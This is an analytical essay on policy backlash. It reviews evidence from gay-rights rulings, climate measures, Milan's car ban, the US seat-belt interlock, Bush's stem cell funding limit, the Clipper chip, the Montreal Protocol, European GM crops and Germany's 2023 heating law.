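People who read about gay rights were no more hostile to gay people or gay marriage than people who read about guns. An invented story might be too weak to upset anyone, so the researchers also used a real event: two major Supreme Court rulings in favour of gay rights, issued on the same day in June 2013. A new group answered the same questions in the following days, and their opinions were no different from the earlier group's. In a later summary, *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) stressed that they had found no backlash even among evangelical Christians.

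A survey taken within days can't rule out a slow change. Paid online volunteers may also differ from other people, but the researchers used other survey data to argue that this doesn't explain their result. They used the same data to argue against the possibility that backlash occurs only when an issue is new. The finding is still quite narrow, because it concerns only opinion, and only about a policy that cost its opponents no money. It does complicate SoRelle's proposal to keep the word "backlash" for reactions to a loss of status, because some people might well have felt such a loss in this case, and the public still didn't turn against the policy.

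If opinion did not move, newspapers' repeated reports of a backlash need another explanation. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) attribute the opposition to organised elites. They later applied this explanation to the best-known example of an anti-gay backlash, in Iowa, where the supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009 and voters removed three of its judges the next year. In *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that anti-gay elites stirred up the opposition. If they are right, the campaign gave Iowans who already opposed gay marriage a way to act on it. The judges lost their jobs either way, so politicians still have reason to fear a backlash led by elites.

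Something similar may be happening with climate policy in Europe. According to Tao and Ryan (2025), strong opposition there typically comes only from the far right. That makes it hard to separate a backlash against climate policy from everything else that drives people to those parties. The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a research centre at the University of California, reports that the political scientist Dustin Tingley warned about this problem at a workshop it held in 2025.

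Comparing a party's vote in one place before and after a policy can be badly misleading. Lega's share of the vote across Italy rose from 17.4 per cent in 2018 to 34.3 per cent in 2019, and the party also surged in places that had no car ban. Someone who looked only at Milan, which had one, might have attributed Lega's entire gain there to the ban.

### Why famous cases are a poor guide

People who warn of a green backlash can point to the German heating law or to the French fuel tax, which the government abandoned in 2018 after the Yellow Vest protests. People remember these cases because they went wrong, and journalists have little to write about when a policy passes quietly and works.

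Selective coverage can make backlash look much more common than it is. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 policies and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, provoke a serious backlash. Journalists and scholars write about 40 of those 50, and about 40 of the 950 that went smoothly. Someone who relied on their accounts would know of 80 cases, half of them backlashes, and would put the risk at 50 per cent, ten times the true rate.

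Careful studies have the same weakness. Stokes chose a province that already had more than 50 anti-turbine groups, and Colantone and colleagues chose a ban that had already caused protests. Their methods give good estimates of how strong the reaction was in those places, but not of how often such reactions occur elsewhere.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because lists of policies omit the many ideas that politicians drop for fear of a backlash. The policies they adopt are probably safer than the ones they drop. If 5 per cent of adopted policies provoke a backlash, the rate could be a good deal higher if politicians adopted everything they considered.

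Patashnik tried to measure how backlash changed over time by coding 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy, published between 1960 and 2019, that contained the word "backlash". The count peaked at 171 articles in 1964, followed by 131 in 1966, 102 in 2017 and 98 in 2016. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade, immigration and many other issues. He took this as a rough sign that the 2010s were another period of intense backlash.

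This measure is very rough, because he counted articles containing a word rather than events. One long fight over health care can add dozens of articles to the count, while a revolt that reporters describe in other terms adds none. Reporters also write about feared backlashes that never happen. Even a perfect count of backlashes would have to be compared with the number of policies that could have provoked one. If the federal government now makes twice as many policies and provokes twice as many backlashes, the risk from each policy hasn't changed.

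Patashnik's case studies are more useful here, because he deliberately included policies that provoked no backlash. SoRelle lists three: the savings and loan bailout, the welfare benefits for people with drug convictions, and the deregulation of air traffic control. Cases like these can show that an explanation is wrong. For example, the welfare benefits contradict the claim that help for an unpopular group always provokes a backlash. SoRelle also lists six policies that did provoke one, but the proportion can't be used to estimate how often backlash happens, because Patashnik picked the cases for what they could teach.

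### What can be said about the odds

To measure how often backlash happens, researchers would have to list every policy of a certain kind before knowing how each turned out, then apply the same test to all of them. Nobody seems to have done this for technology policy, or for climate policy, where researchers have looked hardest. A European research project called BACKLASH has come closest. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the project systematically selected 50 climate policy cases. Comparing these cases could reveal what backlashes have in common, but it would give a rate only if the project drew them from all climate policies, including uncontroversial ones.

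Researchers would also have to agree on what to count. *Climate policy backlash*, a systematic review, found that researchers use the concept in fragmented and inconsistent ways. Under Bishin and colleagues' strict definition, Ontario would not count, because the public as a whole never turned against wind power.

Without a base rate, the best guide to the likelihood of backlash is how the cases differ. Large and lasting turns of public opinion against a policy look rare, although the best evidence for that comes from a single issue. Strong reactions among the people who lose from a policy look much more common, at least when the loss is large, when it falls on them but not their neighbours, and when they know whom to blame. These reactions also seem more likely when somebody offers those people a way to object, as when both opposition parties in Ontario promised to scrap the wind scheme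 and Lega campaigned against Milan's car ban. Backlash looks less likely when the people who lose get something in return, as the Spanish miners did. These patterns come from a handful of cases, which also differ in many other ways.

Giving benefits to supporters may help a policy survive, but it isn't always enough. *Self reinforcing and self undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation* (2020) notes the common assumption that policies last longer when they bring concentrated benefits to some group, or spread benefits more widely over time. British Columbia's carbon tax fits this pattern. Ontario's scheme paid wind companies well but didn't build a strong coalition to defend it.

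Slow erosion is even harder to count, because there may be no election or protest to measure. Denmark used to limit how much nitrogen farmers could put on their fields. In *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, Daugbjerg and Bazzan (2026) found that negative reactions to this limit built up over time but ended it only when a workable alternative appeared. This is the third route that Jacobs and Weaver described. A researcher who studied the limit a few years earlier might have recorded it as having survived opposition.

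An AI rule that made some people's chatbots worse and left other people's alone would be much like the Milan car ban. A government could test whether such a rule had caused a mass backlash by polling both groups before announcing it and again afterwards, and comparing how much each group's views had changed.

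## What happened when governments tried to restrain earlier technologies?

Polls can show whether people have turned against a rule, but history is more useful for learning what happens to the rule's purpose over the next few decades. Three American attempts at restraint met strong resistance: a device that forced drivers to buckle up, a limit on money for stem cell research, and a plan to keep encrypted phone calls open to the police. A fourth restraint, the worldwide treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is still in force after almost forty years. All four cases are famous, so they can't show how often restraint fails.

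### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s American cars had seat belts, but only 12 to 15 per cent of people wore them. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had given up hoping that drivers would change their habits. To reduce deaths, it planned to require protection that worked without any action by the people in the car, mainly air bags.

*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* notes that Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, championed the seat-belt interlock. NHTSA opposed it, and ruled in 1971 that a device that forced people to act did not count as automatic protection. But that October, after Ford officials had met President Nixon, the agency added the interlock to its proposed rule as an option. In 1972 a court struck down most of the rule because the crash test for air bags and automatic belts wasn't objective enough. The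 interlock survived, and from August 1973 NHTSA required it in every new car that lacked automatic protection.

A car with a seat-belt interlock would start only after the driver had sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), NHTSA had paid for just one study comparing belt use with and without the device, and that study used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 per cent of trips in cars with an interlock, against 23 per cent in cars with no system. But belt use was almost as high in cars that only buzzed, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect whichever system they had tried if it were in their own car.

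Many owners did that, and others wrote to Congress. They had another reason to object because the sensors could mistake a bag of groceries on the passenger seat for an unbelted person, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*, written during the fight, reports that the House of Representatives was so impressed by the "volume and vehemence" of the mail that it voted 339 to 49 to kill the requirement. Olson's theory would not have predicted so much mail from scattered drivers with no trade association. Perhaps they wrote because the device angered them again every time they started the car.

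The *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which became law that October, went further than the drivers had asked. NHTSA could no longer require an interlock, or even accept one as a way of meeting its standards. It could not require a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. If it wanted to make anything other than belts compulsory, such as air bags, it had to send the rule to Congress, and the two houses then had 60 days to reject it. (The courts later found vetoes of this kind unconstitutional.)

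The same law gave NHTSA more power over defective cars. Manufacturers had to repair them for free, and NHTSA could inspect factories and demand documents. Mashaw and Harfst argue that over the following decade NHTSA largely stopped setting ambitious standards and turned to recalls. Recalls probably did less for safety than ambitious standards would have, because a later survey traced only 2.4 per cent of accidents to the condition of the vehicle.

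The interlock was only one cause of that shift. Mashaw and Harfst put at least as much weight on the courts, where NHTSA lost six of the ten cases about its rules between 1968 and 1978. The law professor Cary Coglianese doubts that there was a retreat. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial body of rules and that recalls had not risen after its defeats in court. But by his own count, final rules fell from an average of 49 a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the next decade, so both sides agree that rulemaking slowed after the mid-1970s.

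The interlock raised seat belt use for as long as people left it connected. In one study of drivers observed at 138 sites, 59 per cent wore belts in 1974 cars, against 28 per cent in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and light. A study in 19 cities found that 67 per cent wore them in 1974 cars. The gains then shrank as owners disabled the device. The eight-second reminder that replaced it made almost no difference. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder buckled up, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without it. By 1984 only about 14 per cent of Americans wore belts, roughly the same share as before the interlock.

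Belt use eventually rose because of state laws, and carmakers paid for much of the campaign to pass them. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered manufacturers to phase in air bags or automatic belts, but offered to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population made belt use compulsory by April 1989. The industry set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby state by state. It missed the deadline, so the order stood, and drivers got air bags as well as belt laws, which covered 93 per cent of the population by 1992. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts front-seat belt use at 91.3 per cent.

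If NHTSA had never required the interlock, belt use in 1984 would probably have been about the same, and the air bag might have arrived sooner. NHTSA had wanted air bags in every car from the 1977 model year, and *Time* remarked that few members of Congress seemed to realise that their vote against the interlock also threatened the air bag. But the industry was fighting the air bag anyway, and a court had already thrown out the first rule. Supporters estimated that the interlock could save 10,000 lives a year, which was plausible only if drivers would have tolerated it. In 2012 Congress let carmakers use interlocks again to meet federal standards.

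### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

Drivers could get rid of the interlock only by disabling it or changing the law. Scientists who disliked President George W. Bush's policy on embryonic stem cells could instead find a different funder.

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, so researchers hoped to use them against diabetes, Parkinson's disease and many other illnesses. Obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old. President George W. Bush said he wanted to avoid anything that would "encourage further destruction of human embryos", the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. On 9 August 2001 he limited federal funding to research on colonies of cells, known as lines, that already existed. Researchers could still legally study newer lines without federal money.

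The main response came from California. Bob Klein, a property developer from Fresno, chaired a campaign for Proposition 71, a ballot measure. Reuters' *Calif. voters lean toward stem cell measure* (2004) lists Hollywood celebrities and Silicon Valley billionaires among the measure's backers. Bush also had opponents on his own side. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, publicly supported stem cell research that May. Oransky's *California OKs stem cell measure* reports little organised opposition to Proposition 71, although the state was running a deficit.

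Proposition 71 authorised $3 billion in bonds, created a state institute to hand out the money, and wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution. It passed in November 2004, on the day Bush won re-election, with 59.05 per cent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)*. California Healthline's *Approval of Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research Examined* reports that the state expected to raise an average of $295 million a year for ten years and to pay back about $6 billion with interest. Supporters put federal spending under the limit at about $25 million a year.

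The limit reduced research at first. In 2012, the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used publication records to estimate that American output in this field was 35 to 40 per cent lower than it would have been without the policy. Most of the shortfall came in 2001 to 2003. Output then recovered, mainly through work at leading universities and by Americans who collaborated with foreign partners, as some research shifted to people who had other sources of money. California's funding doesn't explain the early part of that recovery, because lawsuits held up its bond sales until 2007.

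Whether the limit ended up enlarging the field depends on how much the federal government would otherwise have spent. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, after about seven and a half years. If federal spending without it would have been F million dollars a year, the limit cost researchers

7.5 × (F − 25) million dollars,

and California's voters put up 3,000 million. The two sums are equal when F is 425. Unless Washington would have spent more than $425 million a year, 17 times the figure that supporters quoted, the fight over the limit brought in more money than the limit kept out.

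This calculation somewhat overstates California's contribution. The campaigners had a reason to quote a low federal figure, and the $3 billion also paid for buildings and other kinds of stem cell work. Money that arrives in 2012 is also a poor replacement for money missing in 2002. Even so, $425 million a year is a lot for a field only a few years old, so a net increase in funding seems likely.

While it lasted, Bush's policy kept federal taxpayers from paying for research on newly destroyed embryos. But if he wanted fewer people to destroy embryos, the policy may well have backfired, because researchers could use California's money to make new cell lines.

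California would probably not have created its institute in 2004 without Bush's limit. The *Los Angeles Times* called the measure an implicit referendum on his order, and supporters justified its cost by pointing to the lack of federal money. Without the limit, they could still have argued that scientists who wanted to make new lines needed another funder, because a separate law, in force since 1996, barred federal money from any research that itself destroyed embryos. In 2020, more than a decade after the limit ended, voters gave the institute another $5.5 billion, this time with only 51.09 per cent in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*.

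### The Clipper chip

By the late 1970s, American officials worried that private use of strong encryption would stop them from listening to criminals and foreign governments. A ban was unattractive because banks and other businesses needed encryption. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would give the public strong encryption while letting the government decrypt messages when it had legal authority.

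The chip scrambled a phone call with a temporary key. It also sent that key along with the call, locked under a second key unique to the chip. The government would keep a copy of every chip's unique key, split between two agencies, in an arrangement called key escrow. Police with a warrant would collect both halves, unlock the temporary key and listen to the call.

Use of the Clipper Chip was voluntary. AT&T agreed to put it in a secure phone, and the White House hoped that other firms would follow, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). The government also had older, compulsory export controls, which limited the strength of the encryption that American firms could sell abroad.

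Three groups opposed the Clipper chip. Civil libertarians objected to the government holding keys for people suspected of no crime. Businesses boycotted the chip and argued that foreign customers would never buy phones whose calls the US government could decrypt. Cryptographers criticized the design. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption but prevent the police from decrypting their calls. The chip sent a block of data meant to give police access, and the receiving chip checked this block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A computer could therefore try made-up blocks until one passed. The call would then go through, but the block would contain nothing that helped the police decrypt it.

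The proposal had failed by 1996, but officials kept trying to tie looser export rules to some form of government access to keys, and firms and privacy groups lobbied Congress against this. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how five committees produced partly contradictory versions of H.R. 850, a bill to lift restrictions on encryption. The administration gave way before Congress agreed on a bill. In September 1999 it announced that firms could export encryption of any strength, with some exceptions, without giving the government access to keys. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

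It is unclear which part of the coalition mattered most. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly article on the end of key escrow, argues that the industry's warning about the growth of American technology firms abroad was decisive. The civil liberties group EFF emphasises massive public opposition and Blaze's discovery, but it took part in the fight and has a stake in how people remember it. The final rules support the first explanation, since they gave exporters most of what they wanted. Still, the firms might have found it harder to oppose the police and intelligence agencies alone.

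The government failed to get access to encrypted calls, and a few years later it gave up most of its control over encryption exports, but it did gain some time. Privacy International's *Fighting the global crypto wars* says that export controls held back strong encryption just as companies were building it into software and networks. Privacy International campaigned against the controls, so it had no reason to exaggerate the government's success, although it had some reason to stress the harm they did.

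Strong encryption would almost certainly have spread without the Clipper chip. Businesses wanted it, the mathematics was public, and software firms would have fought the export controls anyway to protect their sales. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* calls the chip the act that truly launched the conflict, which may be right about the timing. Clipper gave people who had worried separately about exports, privacy and bad cryptography a single thing to oppose. That may have ended the controls a few years sooner, but this is a guess, because no comparable country tried the same export rules without a Clipper chip.

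### The treaty that protected the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s scientists worked out that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone there, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, whose first version required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later revisions required a complete phase-out. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and every country eventually joined.

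DuPont, an American firm, was the world's largest producer of CFCs. Smith (1998) describes how it led the industry's resistance to restrictions between 1975 and 1986, organised an industry group to oppose them and publicly denied that the science justified cuts. But from 1986 to 1988 DuPont lobbied governments to reach a binding agreement quickly, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

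*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) attributes the change largely to profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising replacements in view, but these cost more and would not sell while CFCs were available. For example, if CFCs sold for $1 a kilogram and a substitute cost $4 to make, refrigerator manufacturers would keep buying CFCs, and any firm that built a factory for the substitute would lose its investment. If governments phased out CFCs, the same firm could charge $5 and make $1 on every kilogram, with few competitors who knew how to make the substitute. A ban in the United States alone would have been much worse for DuPont, because its foreign rivals could have kept selling CFCs elsewhere. DuPont had reason to fear such a ban, so an international treaty was in its interest.

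Greenpeace's paper *Du Pont* claims that the industry had always planned to control the market for replacements once regulation came. But Greenpeace was campaigning against DuPont, and a firm with such a plan would hardly have spent a decade fighting regulation. More likely, DuPont's interests changed. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 also made further resistance look hopeless, and Maxwell and Briscoe include its political impact in their explanation.

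The prospect of substitutes made the treaty easier to sign, and the treaty then made them worth producing. In 1987 chemists knew of promising candidates, but manufacturers could not yet order them in bulk. Producers brought substitutes to market after the treaty and competed for the new business (Falkner 2005). The common claim that the treaty succeeded because substitutes existed is therefore only half true.

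The treaty has largely worked as intended. Schaefer, in *The Montreal Protocol*, reports that ozone in the upper stratosphere has increased by 1 to 3 per cent per decade since 2000. The treaty also had unwanted effects. CFC smuggling flourished during the 1990s, and one family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down under the same treaty.

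Schaefer also cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the ozone layer would have collapsed by 2050 without the treaty. In the United States alone, this could have caused 280 million more cases of skin cancer and 1.5 million more deaths from it. These numbers probably overstate what the treaty achieved, because if the negotiations had failed, the United States and other countries might well have passed their own laws, and the ozone hole would have kept up the pressure for a new agreement. But national laws would have come later and left gaps, and CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever people release them.

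### Which differences explain the results

| Restraint | Who bore the cost | Way round it | What producers could gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seat-belt interlock | Every buyer of a new car | Disconnect the device | A cheaper alternative to air bags |
| Stem cell limit | Researchers, and patients hoping for cures | State, private or foreign money | Nothing |
| Clipper chip | Firms selling encryption, and their customers | Buy a different product | Very little |
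| Montreal Protocol | Makers and users of CFCs | Smuggling | A market for dearer substitutes |

These cases differ in so many ways that comparing them proves little. Changes within a single case are better evidence, because much else stays the same. DuPont fought controls on CFCs for a decade, then supported them once it could profit from them, and the treaty followed. American carmakers had little reason to promote seat-belt laws until Dole's offer gave them a chance to escape the air-bag rule, and then they campaigned for the laws across the country. In both cases the producers' interests changed before the policy succeeded. The evidence is clearer for seat belts, because the ozone hole was discovered at almost the same time as DuPont changed its mind.

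But producers' support isn't enough if customers hate the result. Ford wanted the interlock, but drivers got rid of it within about a year.

How widely a rule applied also explains part of what happened. Bush's limit applied to only one funder, and others provided the money. Clipper was voluntary, so businesses could defeat it by not buying it. The Montreal Protocol left much less room for activity to move elsewhere, because countries that stayed out lost access to trade. But the interlock failed even though it applied to nearly every new car in the country.

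Other explanations are plausible but unproven. The Transportation Research Board blames part of the revolt against the interlock on its hasty introduction without proper trials. Slower testing might have fixed the faulty sensors, but it might also have made no difference, since the one study NHTSA paid for had already found that a third of drivers would disconnect such a device. Daily irritation probably mattered as well, because every driver noticed when a car wouldn't start, while few people noticed which gas was in their refrigerator. But the stem cell limit provoked a $3 billion response even though it irritated hardly anyone in daily life.

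The most popular explanation for the ozone treaty's success is that substitutes were available, but the stem cell case gives some reason to doubt it. In 2006 and 2007, researchers in Japan learned to turn ordinary mouse and human cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, without destroying an embryo. This substitute might have made Bush's limit easy to accept, but Obama lifted the limit less than two years later.

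## What happened when governments and companies pushed a technology forward?

Promoting a technology can provoke as much opposition as restraining one. Ontario's government lost votes near its wind turbines. Two larger cases, both in Europe, show more about how such opposition grows. Companies brought genetically modified crops to Europe in the 1990s, and thirty years later European farmers still grow hardly any. In 2023 the German government tried to move homes from gas and oil boilers to heat pumps, but the law it used lasted less than three years.

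### How GM food reached Europe

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering its DNA in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. The American company Monsanto used this method to make soybeans that survived its weedkiller Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Farmers saved work and Monsanto sold more seed and weedkiller, but shoppers got no benefit they could notice.

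At first Europeans seemed willing to eat GM food. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was labelled as GM, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well. That spring the European Union (EU) approved imports of Monsanto's soybeans. American exporters mixed them with ordinary beans, and the first shipments arrived in the autumn. Soya goes into bread, margarine, chocolate and many other processed foods, and no law required a label, so shoppers couldn't tell which products contained the new beans.

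According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto’s public relations stumbles partly responsible for GMOs bad reputation* (2017), British consumers rebelled against GM foods despite the EU's approval, supermarkets boycotted them, and tabloids wrote about "frankenfoods". Monsanto called the British the "sad sacks of Europe" for asking questions.

The push for GM food came at a bad time in Britain, because in March 1996 ministers had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people who ate beef, after telling the public for years that beef was safe. People then had very little trust in official assurances about food. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, quotes a North London woman who said of GM food that year, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry."

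### A £1 million advertising campaign

In June 1998 Monsanto tried to win over the British public with newspaper advertisements. edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* reports that the company spent £1 million on the campaign and aimed it at the "upper socio-economic segment" of society.

As the campaign began, Monbiot (1998) wrote in his column *Counter Spun* that opponents of GM crops feared they had nearly lost. Four of the government's own conservation agencies had asked for a moratorium, and the agriculture minister had replied that there was nothing he could do. But The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* recounts that the campaign's launch coincided with an article by Prince Charles, an organic farmer, who wrote that genetic modification took mankind into realms that belonged to God.

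Monsanto's pollster found growing British opposition to GM food, according to results obtained by Greenpeace. BioWorld reports that the share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable rose from 38 per cent in October 1997 to 51 per cent in September 1998, while the share who were extremely negative rose from 20 per cent to a third.

These figures show that the campaign failed to win the public over, and Monsanto's pollster had no reason to exaggerate the bad news. But they don't prove that the advertisements backfired, as critics often claim. The first poll took place eight months before the campaign, so opinion might have soured before anyone saw an advertisement. The prince's article might also have influenced people, as might a scientist's claim on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats. One of the leaked memos described a "maturing crisis" in Germany, where people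 weren't reading British newspapers.

Monsanto also lost potential allies. It planned to buy a company with a patent on "terminator" technology, which makes a crop's seeds sterile, so farmers must buy new seed every year. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported biotechnology for poor countries, urged Monsanto to give up the technology. He thought it could hurt poor farmers and worried that a backlash would delay useful crops. In 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell such seeds. Its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a London audience that "we have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded", according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically Modified Food Debate*.

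### Supermarkets and governments turn away

Environmental groups, organic farmers and consumer organisations campaigned against GM food, but supermarkets gave the campaign its power. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Other chains then risked losing customers to Iceland, and switching cost them little because they could still buy ordinary soya, for example from Brazil. Coss reported in *European Voice*, a Brussels newspaper, that some of the EU's largest food retailers had rejected GM foods. The tomato purée disappeared from shops too, although its makers had never hidden what was in it.

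Governments then delayed GM crops too. Britain stalled commercial planting in October 1998, despite pressure from President Clinton. The EU approved no new GM crops after that month, and in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU passed those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in May 2004, starting with a type of imported sweetcorn.

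The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, and that nine bans by member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it left the EU's approval system in place. The ruling changed little, because the general halt was already over and many governments went on voting against new crops.

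In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make its members agree and let each country ban the growing of GM crops without having to show that they were dangerous. Seventeen of the 28 members did so across their whole territory. Reuters Events notes that the only GM crop Europeans still grow commercially is a type of maize approved in 1998, in small quantities in Spain and Portugal. The backlash kept GM crops out of most European fields and off ingredient lists, but the EU imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed animals, and shops don't have to label the resulting meat, milk or eggs.

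### New rules for gene editing

The EU is now relaxing its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques. These techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants. A new regulation exempts many of them.

ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) reports that the EU's governments adopted the regulation on gene-edited plants on 21 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it on 17 June. The regulation treats a gene-edited plant as equivalent to a conventional one if it has only a limited number of changes, of a kind that ordinary breeding could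 produce. Other gene-edited plants stay under stricter rules, and member states can still ban farmers from growing them.

According to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, organic farmers may not use any plants made with new genomic techniques, and the regulation will not apply until two years after it enters into force. The old rules therefore still cover gene-edited crops in late 2026.

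This time European farmers expect to benefit. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent farm organisations and co-operatives across Europe, called the vote a "landmark decision". But IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes a long dispute, partly over patents. Seed for the exempt plants needs a special label but food made from them does not, so shoppers will once again be unable to tell which products come from the new plants. Their reaction will partly test how much the missing labels mattered in 1996.

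### Why did Europe reject GM crops?

Shapiro blamed Monsanto's arrogance, and there is good evidence of it. In an account published by IATP, an American farming and trade institute, a Monsanto employee recalls that the company treated warnings of trouble from its European staff as "fringe signals". But Monsanto sold the same unlabelled soybeans in the United States, where hardly anyone objected for years, so bad conduct can't have been enough to cause a revolt.

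The BSE scandal could explain the difference between the two countries, and it fits the timing in Britain well, but it is a poor explanation for the rest of Europe. Austria recorded no case of BSE until 2001, yet about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997. Portugal had one of the worst outbreaks outside Britain, but its farmers still grow GM maize.

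American officials suspected protectionism. Europe grows a lot of maize and very little soya, and during the halt American exporters lost most of their European maize sales while soya kept arriving. This pattern fits protectionism, but it also fits the timing of approvals, since the EU had approved the GM soybeans before the halt but had not yet approved several American types of maize. European companies such as Zeneca and Novartis also made GM crops and lost sales, and the supermarkets had no obvious reason to protect farmers from American competition.

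Regulatory culture is the other common explanation. American regulators judged a GM crop mostly by its traits, much as they would any other crop, and no politician had to vote on it. The EU had separate rules for genetic modification and put each approval to a vote of national governments, so a few hostile governments could stall the process as long as the European Commission was unwilling to overrule them. This helps explain why the halt lasted so long, but it can't explain why the opposition arose, because the same system had approved GM crops until 1998.

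These causes probably worked together. Unlabelled imports took away people's choice soon after a food scandal had destroyed their trust, supermarkets gave them an easy way to refuse, and the voting rules let governments act on the public mood. Europeans' supposed fear of genetics seems less important. The Sentience Institute finds that people consistently support medical biotechnology more than food biotechnology, perhaps because patients can see what they would gain.

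### Germany's heating law

Germans had much more money at stake in the heating law than British shoppers had in soya. About three-quarters of German homes burned gas or oil for heat. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared, the coalition government of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats decided to speed up the switch to cleaner heating.

On 28 February 2023 the press obtained a draft law that would require every heating system installed from January 2024 to get at least 65 per cent of its energy from renewable sources. An ordinary gas boiler can't do that, so the rule amounted to a ban on new ones, starting in ten months. For many owners the main alternative was a heat pump, which uses electricity to draw heat from the air or the ground, so the law was also a strong push for heat pumps.

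The coalition had already announced the 65 per cent rule in its agreement, but with a 2025 start. The leak revealed the earlier date before the cabinet had approved the draft and before anyone could say what help owners would get. The government published the final subsidy terms on 29 December, ten months after the leak.

Until then, owners could only guess at the cost, and the range was enormous. Kistinger, Kögel and colleagues (2026), in *The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy*, put the upfront cost for an average house at €20,000 to €53,000, using reports from only about 110 households. They also compared running costs over 20 years in houses built before 1984. Gas would cost about €260 per square metre, and a heat pump between €185 and €370, depending on how efficiently it ran. In a house of 130 square metres, the owner could therefore save

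(260 − 185) × 130 = €9,750

with an efficient heat pump, or lose

(370 − 260) × 130 = €14,300

with an inefficient one. Newspapers highlighted extreme cases, although most households were unlikely to face costs anywhere near as high.

The government kept rewriting the bill. In March it added gas boilers that could later burn hydrogen, and an exemption for homeowners over 80, which it eventually dropped. In July the Constitutional Court stopped parliament from voting before the summer break because members had had too little time to consider the bill. The version that passed on 8 September differed from the leaked draft in several ways:

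- **Later deadlines.** For existing homes, the 65 per cent rule would apply only once the town had a plan for local heating, by mid-2026 in large cities and mid-2028 elsewhere.
- **More choice.** More kinds of heating counted as renewable, and owners could keep repairing an old boiler.
- **Promised subsidies.** The state would pay 30 to 70 per cent of the cost of a new system, up to €21,000.

The rule itself survived, with fines of up to €50,000 for breaking it, according to *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (2025).

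### What happened to heat pump sales

Industry figures in Umweltbundesamt's *Marktentwicklung Wärmeerzeuger* (2026), from the federal environment agency, give total sales and each technology's share, which work out roughly as follows:

| Year | Heat pumps | Oil and gas boilers | All heating systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 236,000 | 655,000 | 980,000 |
| 2023 | 356,000 | 904,000 | 1,308,500 |
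| 2024 | 193,000 | 496,000 | 712,500 |
| 2025 | 299,000 | 299,000 | 627,000 |

In the year of the fight over the law, manufacturers sold about 250,000 more oil and gas boilers than the year before. This was probably partly because people rushed to buy a boiler while they still could, which is the opposite of what the government wanted. Many of those boilers will run for 20 years. In a written answer to parliament, the government called the energy crisis an important reason for the record year and warned that manufacturers' sales differ from sales to final customers.

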